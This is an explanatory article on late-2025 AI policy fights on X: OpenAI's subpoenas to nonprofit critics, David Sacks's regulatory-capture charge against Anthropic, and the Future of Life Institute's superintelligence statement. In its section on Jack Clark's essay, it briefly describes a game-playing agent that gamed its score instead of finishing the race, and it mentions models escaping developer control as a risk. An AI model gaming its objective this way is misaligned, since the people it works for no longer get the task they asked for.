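# AI Twitter in late 2025: OpenAI's subpoenas, David Sacks against Anthropic, and the superintelligence statement

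## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, and what led up to them

AI Twitter is an informal name for the loose community of researchers, AI company staff, investors, officials, journalists and campaigners who argue about artificial intelligence on X, formerly Twitter. Much of the American argument over AI safety and regulation took place there in the last three months of 2025. Executives answered critics within a day, and employees sometimes contradicted their own companies in public. The posts that remain in print were selected by reporters and newsletter writers. *OpenAI #15*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reprinted a long run of posts about OpenAI, and Mowshowitz sides openly with the company's critics. Such collections preserve what prominent people argued but do not measure opinion on X.

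Much of the quarrel was about who should write the rules for AI. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. At the end of September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when they deploy or substantially change a model, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. The law also protects whistleblowers.

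A lawsuit by Elon Musk also led up to the subpoenas. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a more conventional for-profit business, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for it. OpenAI countersued, calling the bid a feint and accusing Musk of a campaign of "harassment, interference, and misinformation", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk*. The countersuit gave OpenAI a legal ground for asking outsiders about their dealings with Musk.

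### From the August subpoenas to the October thread

Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, worked on SB 53 and filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, which let it advise the court without becoming a party. In early August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). These were two third-party subpoenas, legal demands for documents from someone outside the lawsuit. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. SB 53 was then in its last weeks of negotiation.

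On 19 August, OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. The watchdog group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history, and had gathered more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter about the restructuring. A process server knocked at Johnston's door in Oklahoma while he was away in California, and he then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the group. At least seven nonprofits eventually disclosed that they had received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2025). Besides Encode and The Midas Project, they were the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and the Future of Life Institute, which organised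 the Statement on Superintelligence that October.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but few people on X discussed them until Calvin told the story himself. He told Goldman that he had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 so that the bill would not turn into a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He was also provoked by a LinkedIn post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company "worked to improve" the bill.

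Calvin's thread of 10 October drew about six million views. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode, was not involved in SB 53 and had never spoken to Encode's staff. He allowed that OpenAI's questions about Musk might have been in good faith if it had sent them only to Encode's corporate address. Instead, OpenAI had sent a deputy to his home to demand private messages, including his exchanges with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin concluded that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate the advocates of a bill that would regulate it.

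Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own profit, and that Encode, whose funding "has not been fully disclosed", had quickly filed in Musk's support. He thought it odd enough for a safety group to side with Musk that OpenAI was justified in asking whether competitors were behind it. He called the subpoena a routine step and published its full list of document requests, inviting readers to judge for themselves.

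Johnston answered that this could not explain his case, since neither he nor The Midas Project was involved in Musk's suit. He said that if OpenAI had merely asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish", but it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. In a second reply, Kwon said that several organisations, some of them new, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding and coordination. He also posted Johnston's subpoena and pointed out that SB 53 does not appear in it.

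Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, quoted Calvin's thread and wrote, at what he thought might be a risk to his career, that "this doesn't seem great". He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He did not doubt that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the affair with an earlier crisis, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, exposed OpenAI's use of non-disparagement agreements backed by threats to departing staff's equity. OpenAI had admitted that mistake and corrected it, whereas Kwon admitted no mistake in his two replies.

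### What OpenAI asked Encode for

Kwon's list has nine requests, and they differ a good deal in how closely they bear on Musk.

| No. | Documents requested from Encode | Connection to Musk or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any part Musk played in founding Encode | Musk |
| 2 | Any coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, and one other nonprofit |
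| 3 | Messages exchanged with the same people and bodies about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, and one other nonprofit |
| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk, actual or contemplated | Musk |
| 5 | Every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates | None |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance and structure, and on possible changes to them | None |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | Musk as one example |
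| 8 | Any coordination with Musk on an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk |
| 9 | Everything on the bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI | Musk's bid, and any other |

Requests 1, 4 and 8 fit Kwon's explanation well. If Musk had founded or funded Encode, or helped write the open letter, that would have been relevant to OpenAI's claim that he was running a campaign against the company. Even thezvi found no fault with request 4. In requests 2 and 3, OpenAI went further and treated contact with another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, as if it were as suspect as contact with Musk.

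Requests 5 and 6 contain no such limit. Request 5 covers even a foundation with no connection to any AI company. Request 6 would have required Encode to hand over its strategy notes and its conversations with sources about the restructuring, which Encode was then contesting in public and before state officials.

Request 7 became the centre of the dispute because it demanded everything Encode held on SB 53, with Musk's involvement listed only as one item after the word "including". It would cover a legislative aide's message about an amendment, or a note from an OpenAI employee worried about safety at the company. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, stressed that some of the messages involved former OpenAI staff and that the bill was about whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 also had no evident bearing on whether OpenAI had broken faith with Musk over its nonprofit origins. Calvin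 had complained about this request in his thread, and Kwon's publication of the list confirmed that Calvin had described it correctly.

### How OpenAI's defence holds up

OpenAI's critics objected to such a broad subpoena to a group whose only role in the case was an amicus brief. They did not deny that litigants often subpoena outsiders. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, argued on X that filing an amicus brief does not give a nonprofit the obligations of a party. Encode's brief addressed only whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Page wrote that nonprofits regularly file such briefs and that it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one in the case, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way.

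Page accepted that the countersuit entitled OpenAI to evidence about harassment by Musk, as long as its requests were narrow and had some basis. He thought they met neither condition. Three of the other recipients, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō, had not filed an amicus brief, but like Encode they had campaigned against the restructuring. Page acknowledged that he was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the recipients on an open letter about the restructuring. But Kwon's second reply supports him on the facts, because Kwon also gave those campaigns as the reason for the subpoenas.

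Page and Kwon may have been talking about different things when they disagreed over funding. Page said that Encode's brief already disclosed who had paid for its work on the case, while Kwon complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Both can be true, since a group can name the backers of one brief without naming all its donors. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary was more pointed than Kwon about the company's interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, which drew on the San Francisco Standard, reports that she wanted to know whether the groups' backers held equity in OpenAI's competitors, stakes "worth billions of dollars". It is reasonable to wonder this about a lobbying group. Page replied that wondering creates no general legal right to know who funds one's critics.

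James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell with no announced stake in the matter, was nearly as critical. He told Field that he found it hard to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits, itself a speculative idea, would be relevant to the lawsuit. Such demands might suit a fight between two giant companies, he said, but they were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, which must pay lawyers whether they comply or resist. OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover those fees. People on X disagreed about how strongly to describe OpenAI's conduct. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote of "scorched-earth" tactics and said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic.

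Kwon's explanation of the word "all" deserves more credit than it got. Lawyers do open with wide demands, expect the other side to object, and then negotiate. A recipient with experienced counsel knows this, and Johnston soon learned from lawyers that he did not have to produce everything. But request 7 is strange because of its subject, which OpenAI's lawyers chose, and Kwon's explanation doesn't address that. They reportedly also demanded documents from LASST on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have barred OpenAI's conversion. There is also no sign of the narrowing that Kwon described. Encode filed an objection, and Calvin says that OpenAI never replied to it. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, until the discovery period (when the sides exchange evidence before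 trial) ran out.

It is still unclear whether the process server called Calvin before delivering the subpoena. Kwon said that OpenAI had checked with its outside law firm, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon's account is third-hand, having passed from a vendor to the law firm and then to him. Calvin remembers being so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, has a separate complaint that a phone call would not resolve. She says it is nonstandard to serve a general counsel personally when the organisation has already received its own copy.

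Kwon's claim that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" is true only in a narrow sense. Revanur said that by late summer the company no longer formally opposed the bill but was still lobbying against it in Sacramento. OpenAI's policy staff did lobby against it, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, as Zeff reported in the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). The clearest evidence is a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom's office during the negotiations. In it, Goldman reported, the company urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Kwon called this "harmonization". He had boasted in his first reply that OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code and one of the few companies testing its models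 with the federal government's AI centre, so the proposal would very probably have excused OpenAI from the state's requirements. A company can hold that position honestly, and duplicate rules do have drawbacks, but Calvin had good reason to consider it an attempt to weaken the bill.

OpenAI's intent remains unclear. Lee suggested that the company may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which he did not find much more reassuring. Page thought the requests were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and would harm critics equally either way. Lee's explanation became less plausible after Kwon defended the requests twice. Still, no internal document showing a plan to frighten anyone has become public.

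### What the magistrate judge criticised

The judicial rebuke that Calvin and thezvi both cited concerned Musk's bid, and was narrower than many readers of their posts would have assumed. After learning that Musk had tried to enlist Mark Zuckerberg in the bid, OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over documents. Meta called the request "overly burdensome" and said it had never joined the bid, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's lawyers added that OpenAI already had the relevant documents from him and xAI, and that its "expansive discovery" had no place in the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

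The magistrate judge had earlier let OpenAI look into Musk's bid. In August the judge said the court was reconsidering because of how much discovery the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". At the end of the month the court blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg, and held that the subject must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

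This was not a ruling on Encode's subpoena, though the two overlap, since the subpoena's request 9 is about the bid and requests 2 and 3 mention Meta. The judge's concern about breadth also resembles Encode's. But the judge did not address the demands for SB 53 messages or donor lists, so thezvi goes too far in telling Kwon that the court had admonished OpenAI for pursuing Encode's possible ties to competitors.

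### Costs, documents and the missing link to Musk

The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in the year before the subpoenas. Johnston tried afterwards to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He told Field that this was "another way of constraining speech". Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but its staff still had to plan for the possibility that their conversations with legislators would leak. Several nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation regretted that the fight over subpoenas was drawing attention away from the restructuring and from what would happen to the nonprofit's assets. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy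 still listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders felt uneasy about OpenAI.

OpenAI seems to have got little from the subpoenas. Encode told the company it would not hand over any documents, and Kwon's description of the exchange is consistent with that. Johnston avoided giving OpenAI everything it had asked for, but it is unclear whether he gave it anything. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting, months before receiving its subpoena, that it had no relationship with Musk.

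The public evidence for the suspected link was thin from the start. OpenAI pointed out that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. Musk did once donate to the Future of Life Institute, but that gift had been public knowledge for years, and it isn't evidence of a link to Encode or The Midas Project.

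The bid came up again when Musk's suit went to trial in spring 2026. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that his lawyers opened the way to evidence about it by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination. The jury then found that he had sued too late (*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OPB, 2026), so the verdict did not decide who funded OpenAI's critics. None of the trial coverage discussed here connects Musk to Encode or The Midas Project. OpenAI still alleges on its website that Musk ran a smear campaign through intermediaries and coordinated with Zuckerberg, but its summary of those charges names none of the nonprofits it subpoenaed.

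Encode and OpenAI have since partly reconciled. Revanur had posted a conciliatory statement during the dispute, calling OpenAI's concern about collusion reasonable but criticising its methods. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi suggested to Revanur that she had been intimidated into appeasing the company. Revanur replied that Encode would encounter OpenAI's lobbyists on every state bill it worked on and needed to be able to deal with them. She said relations had improved "quite a bit", and credited the many OpenAI employees who had taken Encode's side. By then OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois safety bill that requires third-party audits, a provision that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53.

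## David Sacks against Anthropic

Four days after Calvin's thread about the subpoenas, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve itself. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then President Trump's "AI and crypto czar". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Anthropic makes the Claude models, competes with OpenAI and had supported SB 53.

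### What Clark argued

Clark first gave "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in *Import AI 431* on 13 October 2025 (Clark, 2025). The essay opens with a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. When people turn on the light to look at AI, Clark said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

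Clark's argument starts with how companies make AI systems. He said developers set up the right conditions and supply computing power, and the result is "more akin to something grown than something made", too complex for anyone to have designed. Clark, a former technology journalist, said he was sceptical by temperament, but that a decade of watching AI's abilities rise with computing power had made him less so.

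He then pointed to the system card (the technical report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. It showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Clark added a preamble explaining that his argument does not depend on whether any model is conscious. The behaviour frightens him because it is a symptom of something in the system that its makers cannot fully explain or predict.

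To show how such a system goes wrong, Clark described a blog post that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was about an agent that learned to play a boat-racing video game by pursuing a high score. The agent found it could earn points by circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same barrel, bouncing off walls and setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model that pursues some confusing stand-in for "be helpful".

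Clark's remaining worry was AI that helps to build AI. Coding tools were already speeding up the labs' developers and contributing to the software that would train later models. He called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency" and said it was not yet self-improving AI. His argument is weakest where he reasons that because the systems are increasingly self-aware, they will "surely" come to think about how they want to be designed. That claim depends on a question his preamble had set aside, and he then says only that he can't rule it out.

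Clark's policy request was mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and the public to make the companies disclose what they know. People worried about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people worried about misaligned systems should force the companies to publish details about such systems. He named no bill and did not ask for licences, a pause or an approval process. A suspicious reader would notice, though, his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and his prediction that some crisis would surely come.

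On its own, the "creature" line conveys very little of this and sounds like a claim that the models are alive. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* described Clark's post using that phrase and a remark about power and unpredictability, but left out the boat, the successors and the request for disclosure.

### The exchange of 14 to 21 October

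On 14 October Sacks quoted Clark's post and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Many of the replies defended Clark's sincerity. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with no commercial reason to help Anthropic, wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere", in a reply that Mowshowitz collected in *AI #138 Part 2*. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounds so strange to ordinary readers unless they believed it. He also found it comic to hear about regulatory capture from an administration that had filled its AI posts with associates of venture capitalists.

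Clark was conciliatory. He wrote on X that working with startups had persuaded Anthropic that simple federal rules were needed, with a threshold to protect small companies, and he compared transparency requirements to the labels on food and medicine. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

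The next day Bloomberg published Lee's column *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Sacks denied that he was targeting anyone, and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said that Anthropic had chosen "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". He had some grounds for this. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration's policy on chip exports to China (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

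Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, sided with Sacks. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to sneak in national laws. He also asked safety groups some fair questions, such as why so few funders backed most forecasts of AI progress, and how often the groups spoke to people who use AI at home or at work. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been annoyed by Sacks's post, conceded that forecasting had not always drawn on enough kinds of expertise and that parts of the field had focused too much on very short timelines.

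On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He said that Greylock, where he is a partner, had invested in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk added "Indeed". Sacks then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

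Sacks's "woke AI" charge conflated two kinds of law. MeriTalk reported that on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, he had complained about recent legislation in both California and Colorado. Colorado's law covers discrimination by automated systems, so it has at least some connection with his complaint, but California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk and has no rules on a model's politics.

Amodei answered the next day without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he listed Anthropic's $200 million defence agreement, its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and its hiring from both parties. He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. On bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most major competitors' models. He said Anthropic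 had disagreed with only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws.

### Testing the charge

The economist George Stigler described regulatory capture in 1971. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Its staff took gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports in the years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The oil industry had corrupted an existing regulator, whereas Sacks was alleging something that happens earlier, when a company helps write rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

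One claim in his post is that Anthropic uses fear as a strategy. If this means that Clark and Amodei don't believe their warnings, it is very probably false. They published the boat example in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged after long experience of corporate spin that the two men "aren't faking it". But a company can profit from a fear it sincerely holds. 404 Media, which had no sympathy for Sacks, pointed out that many of the industry's harshest critics also think such warnings make AI companies look more valuable and help incumbents influence the rules. Albergotti also quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

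Sacks also claimed that startups were being hurt, but SB 53 is a poor example. Amodei wrote that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier-scale models must still publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, though few startups train models that large. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so it had asked for a rule that applied to itself and exempted almost all smaller companies. Mowshowitz adds that Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for a national law.

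Sacks had a stronger argument about the accumulation of state laws. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) quotes his December complaint about "50 different states running in 50 different directions", which he said would be hard on small companies. A startup that SB 53 exempts may still have to comply with a dozen other statutes. But Anthropic did not write those statutes, and Mowshowitz thinks it would have opposed most of the state bills then under discussion if asked.

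Sacks's least accurate claim was that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, on *Lawfare*'s *Scaling Laws* podcast), and Encode and other advocacy groups worked on it. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. It had asked for weaker terms in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and never fully endorsed that bill. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company was behind the states' laws, but reported that it spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

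The moratorium is better evidence for Sacks's case. Anthropic lobbied against it, and its defeat left states free to pass AI laws, including ones Anthropic disliked. But many other organisations also opposed it, and a 99 to 1 vote is hard to credit to one company.

### The capture argument at its strongest

A better version of the argument works even if Anthropic is sincere and the current rules are light. A large developer that already publishes safety documents loses little when a law requires them. The law creates reports, officials who read them and professionals who advise on them. After the next accident, legislators can add audits, tests or approvals to this structure, and every addition costs a small company proportionally more. Exemptions offer limited protection because legislators choose the threshold and can change it. Amodei has said that SB 1047 had a lower threshold than SB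 53, and that Anthropic objected.

Clark's words fit this account fairly well. He told Sacks on X that SB 53 would "generate valuable evidence for future rules at the federal level", and his essay described crises as openings for more ambitious policy. In an interview with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks accused Clark of admitting that pre-approval systems were a stepping stone, according to StationLM's summary, *Replay 2025*. Clark's essay does not propose pre-approval.

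Later events support part of the prediction. By September 2026 California had passed a law setting up a registry of AI auditors, IAPP reported, and Illinois had an audit requirement. These laws added duties for the largest developers and for auditors, but they did not extend the rules for frontier models to startups, a step on which Sacks's argument depends.

Rules could also reach exempt companies through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify, because many startups build on them. In July 2026 Sacks argued that calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his examples, the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, both of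 which he said had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A revenue threshold doesn't protect a startup that loses access to the model its product is built on. This objection is more serious than anything in Sacks's original post, though it concerns policy on open models and has little to do with SB 53.

### Preemption and Sacks's investments

Sacks wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 19 November 2025, word spread in Washington of a draft executive order against state AI laws. *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025), an article republished by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that lawyers who read the leaked text thought parts of it were overbroad and possibly illegal, and noticed how much power it gave Sacks while cutting out other agencies. Congress then declined to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill. The title of Briefly's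 *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* indicates that some of the opposition came from Trump's own side.

According to Benzinga (2025), Sacks defended the plan on X on 8 December as "a question of jurisdiction", not an "AI amnesty" or a moratorium. He argued that companies develop and deploy AI across state lines, and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government. This is a respectable legal argument, and Anthropic also said that it preferred a national standard, but Amodei objected to blocking state laws before Congress had replaced them.

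The order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 relied on lawsuits and funding cuts, as described in Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Sacks on Trump’s AI Executive Order (Video)* (2025). It directed the Justice Department to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of these laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. Finally, it called for a federal bill to override state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

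Sacks's critics said he was the one with a captured regulator. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings, but Gizmodo reported that Craft had invested in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and that Vultron's announcement of the $22 million round mentioned Sacks's White House job. On 30 November The New York Times reported that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks replied on X that the paper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His holdings are a reason to check his claims about a competitor of companies he might profit from, just as Greylock's stake is a reason to check Hoffman's praise, but they do not show that he was wrong about Anthropic.

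### The argument in 2026

Both sides put money into the dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the money in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the industry were repeating a form of Sacks's charge by claiming that safety rules would favour Anthropic.

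Sacks stepped down as czar on 26 March 2026, saying he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 working days a year. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, Bose reported for Reuters. Anthropic's relations with the government got worse without him. The company fell out with the Pentagon early in the year, which Amodei attributed partly to his refusal to offer Trump "dictator-style praise", as quoted in DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

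The October argument resumed on X the following August. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei, who rarely posts, replied at length on 15 August, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He thought that AI does tend to concentrate power, because better models need ever more computation, and that open models only shift the advantage towards whoever owns the most chips.

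Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn was unpersuaded, because San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he granted that big chains find compliance easier. An industry in which each new product needs permission before sale would be a closer comparison to what Sacks feared, and Amodei later moved some way towards that. In October 2025 Anthropic was defending disclosure. By August 2026 Amodei supported government testing of frontier models before release, and of open models as they approached the frontier. More capable models may justify the change, but Sacks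 had warned about this kind of widening of regulation.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks said in September that for AI companies he preferred product liability law, which lets people sue over harmful products, to an approval regime.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).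 The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Encode's Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim considered the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

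The leak gives Sacks's charge some support. Anthropic had drafted regulation that suited it, and even people who had defended the company in 2025 said so. But the draft would have overridden the state laws that Sacks blamed on Anthropic, and critics complained that it asked too little of the big developers. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic, after its treatment by the administration, had come to fear the government's power over it more than weak rules for everyone.

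Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published policy ideas for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted and criticised his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process. He said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

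## The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the day after Amodei published his answer to Sacks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a one-sentence appeal to prohibit superintelligence, a kind of AI that did not yet exist. FLI was one of the nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. Its appeal went much further than SB 53's disclosure rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, and says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts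 and public figures oppose a rush to build such AI.

Almost every term in the statement would need a more precise definition before a legislature could use it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many dissenters would prevent a consensus. Public buy-in could mean a poll or a vote, in one country or in all of them. "Development" is the hardest term, because nobody can confirm that a system outperforms everyone until someone has built it. A working prohibition would have to stop some earlier step, such as very large training runs, and the statement doesn't name one. Mowshowitz, who signed, reads it narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* to mean that nobody should do anything that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

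FLI's own publicity added to the confusion. The launch press release, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026 (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), describes superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the statement's. In the release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says "experts want to ban it".

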